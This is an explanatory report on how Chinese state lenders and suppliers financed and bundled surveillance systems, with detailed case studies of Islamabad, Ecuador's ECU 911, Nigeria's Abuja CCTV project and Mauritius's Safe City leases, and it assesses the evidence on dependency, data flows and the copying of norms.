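# Vendor financing and bundled deals in the spread of AI surveillance and more capable AI

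## How surveillance and AI systems are sold on credit, at a discount or as a package

Vendor financing is credit, deferred payment or a discount that a seller, or a bank working with it, gives a buyer to help them buy the seller's product. Makers of aircraft, power stations and telephone networks have long sold this way. Over the past two decades, companies have sold camera networks, face recognition and police software on similar terms, and some governments now buy AI chips, cloud services and models this way too. The financing often comes with a bundled deal, in which the seller offers several products or services together at a price or on terms that the buyer could not get by buying them separately. Much of the dispute over these deals is about what the buyer gives up in return.

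In the summer of 2009, Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, proposed a surveillance system for Islamabad, the capital of Pakistan. The city lacked the money and had to hold a competitive tender. Yap (2019), in *State Support Helped Fuel Huawei’s Global Rise*, reported from court filings that the Export-Import Bank of China, a state bank that finances Chinese exports, offered to lend $124.7 million over 20 years and to waive most of the 3 per cent annual interest, on the condition that Pakistan choose only Huawei. The government took the loan and dropped the tender.

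### The forms of deal

With supplier credit, the company delivers now and lets the buyer pay later. This wins customers who lack the cash to buy up front, but the company carries the risk of default unless it can pass that risk on. Chinese exporters can pass most of it to Sinosure, the state's export credit insurer. *Chinese Export Credit Policies and Programmes* (Skarp, 2015), a study for the OECD, found that Sinosure covered up to 90 per cent of a supplier's credit, typically expected 15 per cent of the price in advance and generally wanted Chinese content to make up at least 60 per cent of the contract value.

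Under buyer's credit, a bank lends to the customer and the supplier gets its money as it delivers. The bank now holds the risk, of which Sinosure covers up to 95 per cent. China Eximbank's buyer's credits typically finance 85 per cent of a project's cost, and the buyer has to find the rest, according to the China Africa Research Initiative's *Research Guidebook* (2020). Skarp inferred from the bank's accounts that these credits run for around ten years on average, compared with less than five for the credit it gives to sellers.

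The borrower must spend a tied loan on goods or services from the lender's country or from a named supplier, so the supplier wins the contract with few or no rival bidders. When the borrower is a city or a state company, the lender may ask the treasury to guarantee the loan, which leaves taxpayers with the risk that the system fails or costs too much. The lender still bears the risk that the state itself defaults, but some lenders reduce that risk too. *How China Collateralizes* describes commodity exporters whose revenues go to accounts abroad and stay largely out of the government's reach until it has repaid the secured debt.

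China Eximbank offers two kinds of soft loan. A government concessional loan is foreign aid and requires a framework agreement between two governments. A preferential buyer's credit needs no such agreement, usually costs slightly more and is, as the German foundation Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung points out, an export subsidy. Tajikistan used both to fund police cameras for its Safe City project. Its finance ministry signed the two loans, together worth $20.9 million, in May 2013. According to AidData, a research laboratory that tracks Chinese lending, the concessional loan carried 1.5 per cent interest and ran for 20 years, with an 11-year grace period. The preferential credit carried 2 per cent interest and had a nine-year grace period.

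Some police forces get their network without a foreign loan to the state. A telephone company buys and installs the equipment, and the government repays it in instalments, as Kenya's government did. The telephone company bears the risk that the state pays late or not at all, while the equipment maker sells to a solvent commercial customer.

When a company or its government donates equipment, the recipient's risk lies in the spare parts, licences, electricity and staff needed afterwards. The donor gains a working installation to show other cities and is well placed to sell the upgrade. Outright gifts are a small part of Chinese state finance. In *Chasing China*, Parks, Zhang and colleagues (2025) count 35 dollars lent abroad for every dollar given.

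In a free trial, the company bears the cost and the police risk little money until the trial ends. By then officers may have worked cases with the product and stored evidence on the company's servers, which makes a purchase more likely. A multi-year bundle commits the agency from the start to a yearly sum for, say, cameras, storage and software together. The seller may supply the hardware early and recover its cost from later instalments. It gains a steady income and keeps rivals from supplying any of the bundled products. The agency bears the risk that, before the contract ends, it will stop needing one of the products or another company will make a better one.

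### What a safe city system contains

A safe city system is a network of street cameras, police communications and a control centre, often with face and number-plate recognition. Suppliers usually sell it as a turnkey system, which one contractor designs, builds and hands over ready to run, often with training and maintenance. Huawei's descriptions also list crowd monitoring, noise detection, alerts for abandoned objects and social media monitoring.

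Much of this equipment is ordinary and needs no AI, including the cameras, fibre-optic cable, radios, storage and the map on which a dispatcher follows patrol cars. The software that interprets what the cameras record does use AI. Face recognition compares a face in the video with a database of photographs. A number-plate reader turns an image into text and checks it against a list. Video analytics count a crowd, flag an unattended bag or search hours of footage for one vehicle. A supplier can often add these functions to installed cameras later through software, so the number of cameras in a city is a poor measure of how much AI its police use.

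Face recognition also needs photographs to compare faces against, which is one reason the wider package matters. Governments typically buy surveillance tools along with data centres and biometric systems, according to *What is driving the adoption of Chinese surveillance technology in Africa?* (2023), a study from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab. In Pakistan, Huawei took its proposal first to Nadra, the agency that keeps the national identity database.

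The best-known count of such systems comes from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Its *Watching Huawei's "Safe Cities"* (2019) lists 73 Huawei agreements in 52 countries. Of these agreements, 71 per cent were in countries that the monitoring group Freedom House rated "partly free" or "not free", and 71 per cent were in middle-income countries. The count is imprecise because it includes memoranda of understanding as well as contracts, and because a single agreement can cover a whole country or one private commercial development. It measures Huawei's reach as a seller in 2019 and does not show how many cities had working face recognition.

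### From bank to supplier to ministry

Semafor's *Africa’s rising spending on Chinese surveillance tech* (2026) cites researchers at Britain's Institute of Development Studies, who describe a typical package as a $250 million soft loan from China Eximbank, tied to Hikvision cameras and a control centre that Huawei or ZTE builds and services. Few governments publish the documents behind such deals, and Islamabad's became public because people went to court.

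Khan (2012) reports in *SC declares Gilani-approved security project 'non-transparent, illegal'* that Nadra's chairman told the interior ministry a cheap Chinese loan might be possible, and the ministry had the government's foreign-borrowing office work on it. The contract with Huawei dates from 29 December 2009, before officials had prepared the project's basic planning document. The two governments signed a framework agreement for the loan. A petitioner later told the Supreme Court that, under this agreement, Beijing would pay the interest subsidy directly to China Eximbank. According to Dawn, the petition put the rate at 2 per cent, while Yap gives 3 per cent.

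In August 2012 the Supreme Court declared the contract illegal and found the price apparently inflated. Pakistan's Planning Commission had put the project's net present value at $72 million, and departments other than the interior ministry had repeatedly objected that the cost was at least three times the value of the equipment. The judges ordered a new, open procurement in which Huawei could take part. In the month after the judgment, according to unnamed sources cited by Dawn, China again tied the loan to an award to Huawei. Huawei built the system, and in 2016 the Chinese ambassador and Pakistan's interior minister opened it.

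The final payment shows that the risk had fallen on Pakistan's government. Bhutta (2025), in *ECC flays ministry over court appeal*, reports that the loan covered $118.5 million of the price but expired before the final inspection and handover, with $6.17 million still owed to Huawei. China Eximbank refused to extend the loan, and Huawei sued. A Pakistani court ruled in Huawei's favour in October 2023, and a cabinet committee eventually approved the money from the national budget.

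So the lender financed a company from its own country, and Pakistan got the cameras and the debt. In an arrangement like this, no party has a strong reason to push the price down. The supplier wants a high price, the bank's job is to promote exports, and the ministry that wants the cameras is not the one that will repay the loan. A higher price can cancel out what the buyer saves on interest. The grant element, the share of a loan that amounts to a gift, therefore measures how generous the loan's terms are, not whether the purchase is worthwhile.

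Islamabad's terms also date from a time when Chinese lending was more generous. Parks and colleagues found that the share of China's overseas lending and grants that qualifies as aid fell from 22 per cent in 2000 to 1 per cent in 2023, and that the average grant element of its loans dropped from 7.4 per cent to 1.4 per cent. By 2023, however, richer countries took 76 per cent of the portfolio, so the averages mostly describe lending to them, and a poor country may still get a camera loan on soft terms. Commercial creditors lend as well as state policy banks. Boston University's *Brokers on the Ground* reports that Chinese commercial creditors, including providers of supplier credit, lent African governments $29.2 billion between 2000 and 2024.

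### Why sellers subsidise and buyers accept

A seller that gives up money at the start expects to earn it back. In 2019, CSIS listed the likely returns for Huawei: high replacement costs that lock the customer in, a larger share of growing markets, the spread of its technical standards, and access to foreign data to improve its products. China Observers' *Surveillance Capitalism with Chinese Characteristics?* stresses another motive, which is that the camera contract puts the company in line for later upgrades of the network. Lock-in and upgrades are ordinary commercial motives, familiar to American software companies too. The data motive is harder to establish, because it depends on the data actually reaching the supplier.

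Governments finance exports to keep factories busy at home, ease domestic competition and give their ambassadors projects to inaugurate. Sinosure describes its task as serving "the state strategy". Other countries do this too, and Yap notes some $10 billion in export credit assistance for Sweden's technology and telecoms sector, but China's support differs in scale and terms. Over two decades China Eximbank and China Development Bank, another state lender, made available more than $30 billion in credit lines for Huawei's customers. In at least Huawei's first decade abroad, the two banks lent to customers in developing countries at about 3 per cent, roughly half of China's benchmark rate. Analysts and customers told Yap that state support helped Huawei to undercut rivals by some 30 per cent.

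A credit line, however, only limits how much customers can borrow. Huawei replied that customers had seldom drawn more than 10 per cent of China Development Bank's $30 billion line. One of its executives had said in 2011 that the bank had lent customers $10 billion since 2004. Both statements can be true if customers borrowed and repaid over the years. Most of what Huawei sold was telephone and internet equipment, so the money did not go mainly to surveillance. Even an unused line helps a bidder. Fred Hochberg, a former head of the Export-Import Bank of the United States, told Yap that such a bidder is like a house-hunter with a mortgage already approved.

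Buyers also pursue these deals for their own reasons. DFRLab, responding to studies that look only at the supplier, found officials in Kenya, Uganda, Ethiopia and South Africa approaching Chinese firms. These officials want to fight crime and terrorism, and they face an infrastructure funding gap across Africa of up to $107.5 billion a year. Chinese lenders do not ask for democratic reforms. Ministries with few engineers benefit from buying a package from a single contractor. A long grace period also suits ministers who will leave office before the principal falls due. CSIS's *China's Smart Cities in Africa* lists regime survival as another need that these systems meet.

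It is hard to tell from outside which of these reasons matters most. In the 2019 count, a country's income predicted the purchase of a Huawei system about as well as its freedom rating did. This is at least as consistent with governments choosing the systems for their price as with governments wanting them for repression. It does not show that the purchases were wise. Suppliers' claims about falling crime are difficult to verify, and DFRLab found that African governments acquired the tools without public consent or robust accountability.

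### What would count as evidence

Three worries recur in the debate over these deals, and each needs its own kind of proof.

Dependency is a buyer's inability to run, repair, replace or leave a system without its supplier or lender, except at high cost. Good evidence of it would be a clause that forbids other suppliers, cameras that stopped working when a maintenance agreement lapsed, or a failed attempt to switch. A long contract or a large debt does not establish it. If a police force maintains the system with its own staff, or gives the next phase to a competitor, that is evidence against dependency. Pakistan has budgeted about Rs2.7 billion of federal money for 2026–27 to expand Islamabad's system, according to the Associated Press of Pakistan's *Safe City Islamabad expansion gets Rs2,699.339 million in PSDP 2026-27* (2026). Domestic funding reduces reliance on the lender, but reliance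 on the supplier still depends on whose equipment the money buys.

Data flows are movements of footage, biometric records or other information from the system to the supplier, its government or another outsider. Proof would be network logs, a contract that provides for the transfer, or an independent technical audit. Hardware alone shows only that a transfer was possible. Data Center Dynamics reported that in Lahore, where Huawei won a contract in 2016 for 10,000 cameras, the provincial safe city authority found undisclosed WiFi cards in the camera cabinets and had them removed. The cards could have given someone access to the system, but their discovery does not show that anyone used them or that data left Pakistan.

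Norm export is the spread of a supplier country's rules and habits for using a technology. Evidence of it would be a police manual, training course, technical standard or draft law that follows Chinese practice and that officials adopted because of the deal. A Chinese camera on a Kenyan street is not enough. A government that already spied on its opponents and bought a better tool for doing so has imported equipment but kept its own norms. The CSIS study of African smart cities explains most misuse there this way, attributing it to African leaders acting on their own account.

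For all three, it also matters whether the deal changed who obtained the capability or only who sold it. The financing caused diffusion, the spread of a technical capability to users who did not have it, if the city would otherwise have gone without. If another vendor would have supplied the same system in the same year, the financing only moved the sale from one company to another. Rival bids, the buyer's own budget and comparable purchases elsewhere help show which happened. The evidence from Islamabad is mixed. Pakistan's Supreme Court heard that various other Chinese companies could have offered similar goods, and the citizen who brought the case cited a comparable project in Karachi at $8 million. On this evidence, the tied loan determined the seller and the price. Yet Islamabad did not have $124.7 million, and without credit it might have bought a much smaller network, or bought one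 years later.

China Observers put China's share of Africa's surveillance-technology imports in 2023 at 51 per cent and the European Union's at 22 per cent, so African buyers do have other suppliers. But the figures don't show whether those suppliers offer similar credit, and a European camera at full price is a poor substitute for a Chinese one that comes with a 20-year loan.

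## Ecuador: an emergency-call network paid for with a Chinese loan

ECU 911 is Ecuador's national emergency service. People dial one number for the police, an ambulance or the fire brigade, and staff in the control rooms that take the calls also watch thousands of street cameras. A Chinese state company, China National Electronics Import & Export Corporation (CEIEC), supplied the technology, and China Development Bank lent the money. Álvarez-Velasco and Vila-Seoane (2023), in *La cooperación entre Ecuador y China en tecnologías de seguridad*, call ECU 911 the largest public-security project by a Chinese company in Latin America. They draw on interviews with five officials, three of whom had held senior posts at ECU 911. The officials know how the deal came about, but they also have reason to defend it.

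### From the Beijing Olympics to the first control room

In 2008 Quito had 136 street cameras, and Ecuadorians had to choose between several emergency numbers. That year the government sent a commission of security and navy officials to study systems in Argentina, Brazil, China, England, Spain and the United States. In Beijing, officials saw the network the city had used for the Olympic Games. According to Álvarez-Velasco and Vila-Seoane, China offered to finance a similar one, adapted to Ecuador's needs, on condition that CEIEC build it. A second commission went to Beijing in January 2011 to settle the terms, and Ecuador's coordinating minister of security signed an agreement with CEIEC soon afterwards.

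President Rafael Correa opened the first centre on 6 February 2012 in Samborondón, outside Guayaquil, and the Quito centre opened that December. CEIEC wrote the software that connects the system and assembled equipment from other companies, most of them Chinese, though the data storage came from the American firm Hewlett Packard. Huawei's share is hard to measure. AidData's *CDB provides $240 million loan to set up security service ECU 911* attributes many of the cameras to Huawei, but the reports it cites from the finance ministry show only about $1.6 million of direct purchases from the company between 2014 and 2016. CEIEC may have bought more Huawei equipment itself, which would not appear in those reports.

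Both AidData and the interview study count 16 centres. The number of cameras depends on the year. AidData gives about 4,300, while Álvarez-Velasco and Vila-Seoane give about 4,600 for 2016 and some 6,400 later. The usual figure of 3,000 staff comes from a 2019 New York Times investigation, and the other accounts that use the figure took it from there.

### The loan and the oil

The $240 million for ECU 911 is an estimate. Álvarez-Velasco and Vila-Seoane take it from AidData, which infers that the money "likely" came out of a loan of about $2.05 billion that China Development Bank made to Ecuador in June 2011. The contracts for the larger loan are public, so its terms are well documented.

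According to AidData's record of the 2011 loan, the part that probably paid for ECU 911 carried fixed interest of 7.159 per cent over eight years, with a two-year grace period. On $240 million, the interest would be about $17 million in the first year. Pakistan had borrowed far more cheaply for Islamabad's cameras. Ecuador had less choice because its 2008 default had shut it out of the usual markets, according to autonomia.digital's *The Impact of China’s Digital Security Model in Ecuador* (2026), a critical account that cites no sources.

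Oil secured the loan. While the agreement ran, the state oil company Petroecuador had to sell at least 72,000 barrels a day to PetroChina, at a price based on the American benchmark. PetroChina paid the proceeds into an account that Petroecuador held with China Development Bank in China. Petroecuador had to keep enough cash there to cover 130 per cent of the repayment due each quarter. The oil backed the whole $2.05 billion, which also paid for power stations and a wind farm. ECU 911 accounted for roughly 12 per cent of the loan, so it is misleading to say, as accounts of the deal sometimes suggest, that Ecuador swapped its oil for cameras.

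AidData also notes that Ecuador could spend this part of the loan as it chose. If so, the obligation to hire CEIEC came from the Chinese offer that the officials describe, not from the loan contract. The effect on rival bidders was the same as that of a tied loan.

### Contracts without a tender

The offer named the contractor, which left no room for a competitive tender, and the ministry did not hold one for the buildings either. In December 2011 it awarded the construction of the control centres to another Chinese company, CAMC Engineering, for $61.8 million. CPCCS (2019), a state oversight body, reports that CAMC delivered only seven of 12 regional centres, though it appears to have collected the full price. In April 2013 the ministry hired CEIEC for a further $38.1 million to finish the work, bypassing the state agency that handles public works contracts.

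Auditors from the Comptroller General's office examined both contracts and concluded in 2017 that the state had paid CAMC $9.5 million and CEIEC $23.7 million without justification, according to a report obtained by the investigative outlet La Fuente. For cabling in three centres, CEIEC charged the state $2.8 million, while the subcontractor that did the work had charged CEIEC $0.8 million. The auditors referred the matter to prosecutors as possible embezzlement. These are audit findings, not convictions. CAMC's representative answered that the reference prices had only been estimates.

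The loan terms became public late and only in part. Ecuador took seven oil-linked loans from Chinese banks between 2009 and 2016, and by 2022 the finance ministry had published the contracts for two of them, including the 2011 loan. A former finance minister explained in The Cuenca Dispatch's *Prior oil backed debt contracts favored China* (2022) that confidentiality clauses allowed publication only after a loan's term had ended, which would mean Ecuadorians could read the contract only when it was too late to object. The prices CAMC and CEIEC paid their subcontractors are still unknown, because both companies cited confidentiality clauses when the auditors asked.

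### Police video at the intelligence agency

In April 2019 Paul Mozur, Jonah Kessel and Melissa Chan reported in The New York Times that Ecuador's domestic intelligence agency, Senain, also received footage from ECU 911. Ecuador Times' *Espionage to detractors of the correismo was forged from the Ecu 911* (2019) relays the main findings. Jorge Costa, a former head of Senain, confirmed that the agency had access to a "mirror version" of the police system. Mario Pazmiño, a retired colonel and critic of Correa, said a camera went up near his home in 2013, in an area with little crime, and pointed directly at the floor where he lived.

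The evidence for the access is good. An intelligence official whom Álvarez-Velasco and Vila-Seoane interviewed in 2022 also acknowledged it but denied that the agency had used ECU 911 to spy on citizens. The official said staff seldom looked at the footage and found little of strategic value in it. The agency used Watson, an AI product from the American company IBM, for daily analysis.

The evidence that the agency used the cameras against particular critics is weaker. It rests largely on Pazmiño's testimony and the camera's position, which cannot show who was watching. Álvarez-Velasco and Vila-Seoane object that the reporters consulted nobody from Correa's government and published during a feud between Correa and his successor, Lenín Moreno. This complaint about balance is fair, but it does not weaken the admission about access. All of this evidence concerns video passing between Ecuadorian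 offices, not whether suppliers receive data from such systems.

President Moreno said in April 2019 that the previous government had perversely used ECU 911 for espionage, according to Global Voices' *‘We are living under constant video surveillance in Ecuador’* (2022). The accusation suited Moreno, who was by then Correa's opponent. ECU 911 did not answer when Ecuador Times asked how it handled recordings.

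The main institutional change came before the investigation, when Moreno announced the abolition of Senain in March 2018. A new Centre for Strategic Intelligence replaced it, but LatinNews' *Ecuador terminates then resuscitates intelligence agency* said Senain would survive "in all but name". El Telégrafo's *Moreno* noted at the time that nobody had proved the spying accusations or brought them to court. Closing an agency does not by itself cut a video link or determine who may watch, and as late as 2021 the digital-rights group Access Now was criticising Ecuador's lack of a data protection law. According to autonomia.digital, a 2026 resolution now requires impact assessments, limits on how long data is kept and human oversight of decisions based on algorithms.

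### Emergencies, crime and the people watching

ECU 911 has its best record as a telephone service. Between 2012 and 2016 it took about 62 million calls, or about 34,000 a day, of which about 10 million were emergencies that needed a response. These totals measure how much people used the service, but not how much sooner help arrived. Officials credit it with coordinating help after the earthquake of April 2016 and during the COVID-19 pandemic. Moreno and his successor, Guillermo Lasso, both kept it running, although they had turned away from Correa's policies. One official also said ECU 911 had proved its worth during the protests of October 2019, but cameras that can guide an ambulance through a crowd also film the people in it.

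The evidence that it reduced crime is much weaker. By January 2018, crime had fallen 11.8 per cent since the system's introduction, according to Ecuador's statistics institute. But homicides had been falling since 2009, before the first centre opened, and autonomia.digital points to police reforms and social programmes as other causes. From 2020 violence rose steeply, with the cameras still in place. Neither the fall nor the later rise shows whether the cameras worked, because much else was changing at the same time.

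Staffing gives some idea of what the cameras could do. When the American reporters visited the Quito centre, 30 police officers were on hand to check 800 cameras, or about 27 each. Many of the network's 3,000 staff answer telephones or dispatch vehicles, so dividing the national number of cameras by total staff greatly understates how many each observer has to check. Democratic staff of the U.S. Senate Foreign Relations Committee infer in *Senate Prints 116-47* (2020) that the system is probably better suited to spying on individuals than to fighting crime. A few operators can indeed follow one person more easily than they can watch a city, but the argument leaves out recorded video, which detectives can search after a crime even if nobody watched it live.

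### Bolivia, Venezuela and the question of copying

Ecuador's officials say they took their video surveillance practices from Britain and their emergency-call procedures from the United States, and that Britain's College of Policing sent specialists to train the operators. They say only a small group went to China, where it learned just how to run the equipment. Autonomia.digital says hundreds of officials trained in China between 2011 and 2025 and absorbed a doctrine of social stability and centralised data. Neither account identifies an Ecuadorian rule or manual that follows a Chinese one, so the evidence that China exported its norms to Ecuador is weak.

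Álvarez-Velasco and Vila-Seoane found that CEIEC used ECU 911 as a showcase for selling similar systems to other governments in the region. Venezuela is the better-documented case of copying. The Senate staff cite a December 2013 notice in which Ecuador's risk management agency announced that Venezuela would replicate the ECU 911 model. CEIEC built the Venezuelan system, SIMA, in 19 states. However, the link between the two systems is not clear-cut. According to the interview study, SIMA has operated since 2013, so CEIEC may have won the work before the announcement. By 2015 another Chinese company, ZTE, was helping to build six emergency centres in Venezuela.

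The Venezuelan network's size is also in doubt. Álvarez-Velasco and Vila-Seoane attribute some 30,000 cameras to SIMA, but the Senate staff give that number only as a goal. Aray (2026), in *Ven 911 alcanza más de cuatro mil 200 cámaras instaladas*, reports just over 4,200 cameras for VEN 911, Venezuela's current emergency service. Its name and its mix of calls and cameras resemble those of Ecuador's service, but this doesn't establish a link between the two.

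In Bolivia, CEIEC built BOL-110, which also combines cameras with the coordination of police and emergency services. The Senate staff write that Ecuador's decision prompted Bolivia to adopt its system. That may be right, but the shared contractor does not prove it, because CEIEC could have sold Bolivia the same product without Ecuador's example influencing Bolivian officials.

### Maintenance and debt up to 2026

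CEIEC gave ECU 911 the source code for its software, so Ecuador could in principle have maintained and changed it alone, but Ecuadorian technicians never altered the code and asked CEIEC to make changes instead. CEIEC's support ended in December 2018, and ECU 911 declined to renew it at a price officials considered arbitrary. In November 2020 the United States sanctioned CEIEC over its work for Venezuela's government, which made a new contract harder for Ecuador, whose currency is the US dollar. Álvarez-Velasco and Vila-Seoane say that upgrading without CEIEC would be technically possible but extremely expensive, because it would mean replacing all the equipment.

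Ecuador depended on CEIEC, and the company seems to have tried to profit from this. It was only a partial dependency, because the network kept working for years without the company's support. The contract contributed to the dependency, but so did Moreno's budget cuts, which held back upgrades, and American sanctions, which narrowed Ecuador's options.

In May 2021 an opposition legislator said that 17 per cent of the cameras, about 1,000, had passed the end of their service life. Autonomia.digital writes that more than 17 per cent became inoperative from 2022. A camera past its service life may still work, so the claims differ, and the second may misreport the first.

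If AidData has matched the original system to the right loan, Ecuador no longer owes anything for it. Ecuador repaid the whole 2011 facility early, on 27 September 2018, which also released the oil sales contract from its link to the loan. But it continued to borrow for the police. In November 2019, seven months after Moreno had denounced the misuse of ECU 911, China Eximbank committed 733.6 million yuan for 100 community police units and six community surveillance units. AidData's *China Eximbank provides RMB 733.6 million government concessional loan* puts the last scheduled repayment in October 2039.

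In 2021 the US government also tied financing to the choice of supplier, signing a $3.5 billion agreement with Ecuador on condition that the country keep Huawei out of its 5G mobile networks. Ecuador's newer security technology increasingly comes from the United States and Israel, according to autonomia.digital, but several cities have built their own camera systems, largely with Chinese equipment.

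ECU 911 was still operating in August 2026, when *Ecuador suma 1.150 cámaras retiradas* (Sotomayor, 2026) reported that the service had taken down 1,150 clandestine cameras in various cities. That month the national government took control of Quito's municipal video surveillance. The mayor replied that the city had not misused its cameras and that ECU 911 also had access to them (Teleamazonas, *Pabel Muñoz*, 2026).

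## Nigeria and Mauritius: two loans from the same Chinese bank

China Eximbank lent money for a police network in Nigeria in 2010 and for another in Mauritius in 2018. Both loans run for 20 years and require only interest payments for the first seven, and their rates are half a percentage point apart. Nigeria's network stopped working within a few years. Mauritius opened its command centre in 2019, but the rest of the project ran late and the police would not show the contracts to the state's auditors. Since the lender was the same and the terms were similar, most of the difference in results must have other causes.

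### What Nigeria bought

Nigeria's government signed a $470 million contract with ZTE on 7 August 2010. *China’s ZTE Under Investigation in Nigerian Security Network Failure* (Morris, 2016) reports that it held no competitive tender. AidData's *China Eximbank provides $399.5 preferential buyer’s credit* records that in December China Eximbank agreed to lend 85 per cent of the price, $399.5 million, at 2.5 per cent interest, and that the state provided the other $70.5 million. These terms were not specific to surveillance, since AidData's *China Eximbank provides RMB 2.3 billion government concessional loan* lists the same rate, maturity and grace period for a national data network that Huawei built in Nigeria.

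Cameras were a small part of what Nigerians call the Abuja CCTV project. Most of it was a national voice and data network, with 675 base stations and capacity for 1.5 million lines. ZTE also supplied video conferencing for police commands, police databases and an emergency service on the numbers 911 and 912, and installed 2,000 solar-powered cameras, half in Abuja and half in Lagos. Timasaniyu Ahmed-Rufai, the project's consultant, told a parliamentary committee in 2016 that video surveillance made up less than 8 per cent of the project, according to Nigerian Tribune's *Chinese loans*. AidData's list of components does not include face recognition.

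### Why the network went dead

By 2013 several of the installed systems were offline or in disrepair, according to *Nigeria Emerges as Africa’s Largest Buyer of Smart City Surveillance Technology* (Onyeagoro, 2026). ZTE and Ahmed-Rufai blame the government. Ahmed-Rufai said a team of 25 engineers had checked every stage and everything worked at handover, but officials then declined to pay for running it. The cameras depended on base stations that needed power, so the cameras could not work once engineers had shut the network down. The special telephones meant for the security agencies had also been locked away.

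Ahmed-Rufai was defending payments he had approved. He had also run NigComSat, the state satellite company that was supposed to operate the network. In 2020, a NigComSat spokesman gave a different account, saying the company had come in only after completion and that the project "was not successfully executed". Some witnesses at the 2016 hearings blamed careless work by ZTE, and Morris mentions exploding batteries.

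Figures that Nigeria's finance ministry released in May 2026 give ZTE's critics some support. Nigeria Housing Market's *Federal Government Faces Transparency Questions Over $460m Abuja CCTV Contract* reports that Nigeria received 61,970 of the 68,005 items it expected, or about 91 per cent. That seems to contradict ZTE's claim to have completed everything, but the shortfall does not explain why the delivered equipment stood idle. AidData attributes this to the high cost of running the network, and vandals and road accidents then destroyed much of the camera equipment. Most likely, the state bought a network it had not budgeted to operate, though poor delivery may have added to the problem.

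President Muhammadu Buhari announced in June 2020 that the system was working again. When the Nigerian Tribune asked the ministries about the project, it found that the project had been abandoned and that no department would say it was in charge.

### The inquiries and the repayments

The House of Representatives examined the award of the contract in 2011 and held hearings on the project's failure in 2016. Between those two inquiries, a federal court told the anti-corruption police to investigate. None of these efforts produced a public account of where the money went. In May 2023, after a suit by the Nigerian campaign group SERAP, the Federal High Court ordered the government to publish what it had paid and to whom, Premium Times reported. According to Nairametrics, the judge said the finance minister could not possibly be unaware of the sums. The order refers to a $460 million loan, a figure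 that matches neither the actual loan nor the value of the contract.

The ministry replied by letter only after SERAP began contempt proceedings in January 2026. It confirmed the loan and named ZTE as the main contractor, but said it had no detailed records of which Nigerian subcontractors were paid. It is not yet known whether Nigeria paid for the 6,035 missing items. SERAP objected that the letter did not explain them either, according to The Guardian Nigeria's *SERAP demands disclosure of contractors in $460m Abuja CCTV project*.

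Nigeria had nonetheless paid China Eximbank $92.2 million in principal and $89 million in interest by the end of 2020. The principal falls due in half-yearly instalments of about $15.4 million, the last in September 2030. If Nigeria has kept to the schedule, it still owes about $123 million in principal in December 2026. Because of the grace period, the first repayment of principal was not due until December 2017, when the network had been idle for years and the government that signed the contract had left office.

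The Nigerian Tribune writes that China Eximbank would take over the facility if Nigeria failed to repay. It cites no contract clause to support this, and a derelict telephone network would be poor security for a loan of this size.

### How a dead network came to top a list

In March 2026 the Institute of Development Studies (IDS) called Nigeria Africa's largest buyer of smart city surveillance. The IDS report, as quoted in Ozibo (2026), *Nigeria leads Africa’s $2.1 billion AI surveillance spending with $470 million investment*, put Nigeria's spending on AI-enabled face and number-plate recognition at over $470 million. Ozibo's table lists 10,000 smart cameras beside that sum. ADF Magazine (2026) then described the spending and the cameras together as a purchase made in 2025.

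The $470 million and the 10,000 cameras seem to belong to different projects. Onyeagoro identifies the money as the 2010 ZTE contract. The cameras match a 2019 expansion in which Lagos State added 10,000 cameras with face recognition to some 13,000 from an earlier scheme. If this is right, Nigeria did sign the biggest contract on the IDS list, but it was for a police telephone network with 2,000 cameras, most of which are long gone. The figure is therefore a poor measure of Nigeria's spending on AI surveillance, which could be lower, or higher once purchases by Lagos and other states are included.

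The second-largest figure on the list, $456 million for Mauritius, is also easy to misread, because it is the value of two 20-year leases and more than half of the payments were still to come in 2026. Nigeria and Mauritius together account for over two-fifths of the $2.1 billion that IDS counts across 11 countries.

### Mauritius: a loan behind a lease

AidData records an earlier Chinese loan to Mauritius for police cameras, made in 2005 through China's commerce ministry. Ten years later, Huawei sent the government an unsolicited bid for a much larger system. *The Trappings of the Mauritius Safe City Project* (2022), a paper from Stanford's Hoover Institution that the newspaper L'Express reprinted, describes how a plan to upgrade the existing cameras grew into a safe city system for the whole island.

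In late 2017 the cabinet chose Mauritius Telecom, a partly state-owned telephone company, to provide the system. The government avoided a tender by using a clause that exempts purchases from the procurement law when the prime minister decides that they protect national security. Three sets of contracts followed:

- On 19 December 2017 the police signed two leases with Mauritius Telecom, one for the cameras and command centre and one for radios.
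- In the same month Huawei signed the commercial contract to supply and build the system.
- On 1 April 2018 Mauritius Telecom borrowed $73.7 million from China Eximbank at 2 per cent, to cover part of Huawei's price. The state guaranteed the loan.

The police pay rent to the telephone company, the telephone company repays the bank, and taxpayers are liable if it can't. AidData's *China Eximbank provides $73.7 million preferential buyer’s credit for Safe City Project* puts the rent for the cameras at $13 million in advance, then $16.6 million a year for seven years and $21.6 million a year for the next 13. With the radios and some steel poles added later, the total is $465.3 million before tax.

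The camera rent rises by $5 million a year after the seventh year, at about the time Mauritius Telecom starts repaying the loan's principal at roughly $5.7 million a year. The company appears to have timed the increase in what it charges the police to the end of its own grace period. Over 20 years, it will pay the bank about $94 million including interest, only a fifth of the rent it will collect. The rest has to cover the remainder of Huawei's price and whatever the company spends on the network. Outsiders have not seen the contracts that would show how much is left as profit.

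The order was for 4,000 smart cameras, 4,500 smartphones and about 1,000 radios. The government opened the main command centre in August 2019, but the system was still not fully working 18 months after the planned completion date. L'Express' *Rapport de l’Audit- Safe City* (2021) quotes the auditors' finding that acceptance tests had covered 756 of 2,000 camera sites and that one of seven smaller command centres was in service. AidData lists the causes as a change of poles, server problems, cameras whose serial numbers did not match the specification, and communications equipment that its maker had stopped supplying.

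### The contracts the auditors could not read

Mauritius's constitution gives the Director of Audit access to all books and records relating to the public accounts. When the auditors asked for the Safe City leases, the police cited a non-disclosure clause and let them see only extracts. The auditors could not verify about Rs760 million in payments. They also saw no evidence that anyone had assessed whether the rent was fair.

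Lex's legal column in the Mauritius Times, *Can an ICAC investigation override the constitutional powers*, quotes the confidentiality clause from one of the leases. Each side must keep the other's "proprietary information" in strict confidence and may not pass it to a third party without the other's written permission. The police and Mauritius Telecom could therefore have agreed to give the auditors access.

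The prime minister told parliament that the auditors should have asked the Attorney General for advice. Lex replied that the law provides for such advice on the meaning of legislation, not of a clause in a lease, and that the constitution should prevail over a contract. The auditors themselves questioned whether the clause was constitutional. In 2022, when ministers tried to blame Sherry Singh, a former head of Mauritius Telecom, for the project, L'Express pointed out that the prime minister had repeatedly defended it in parliament.

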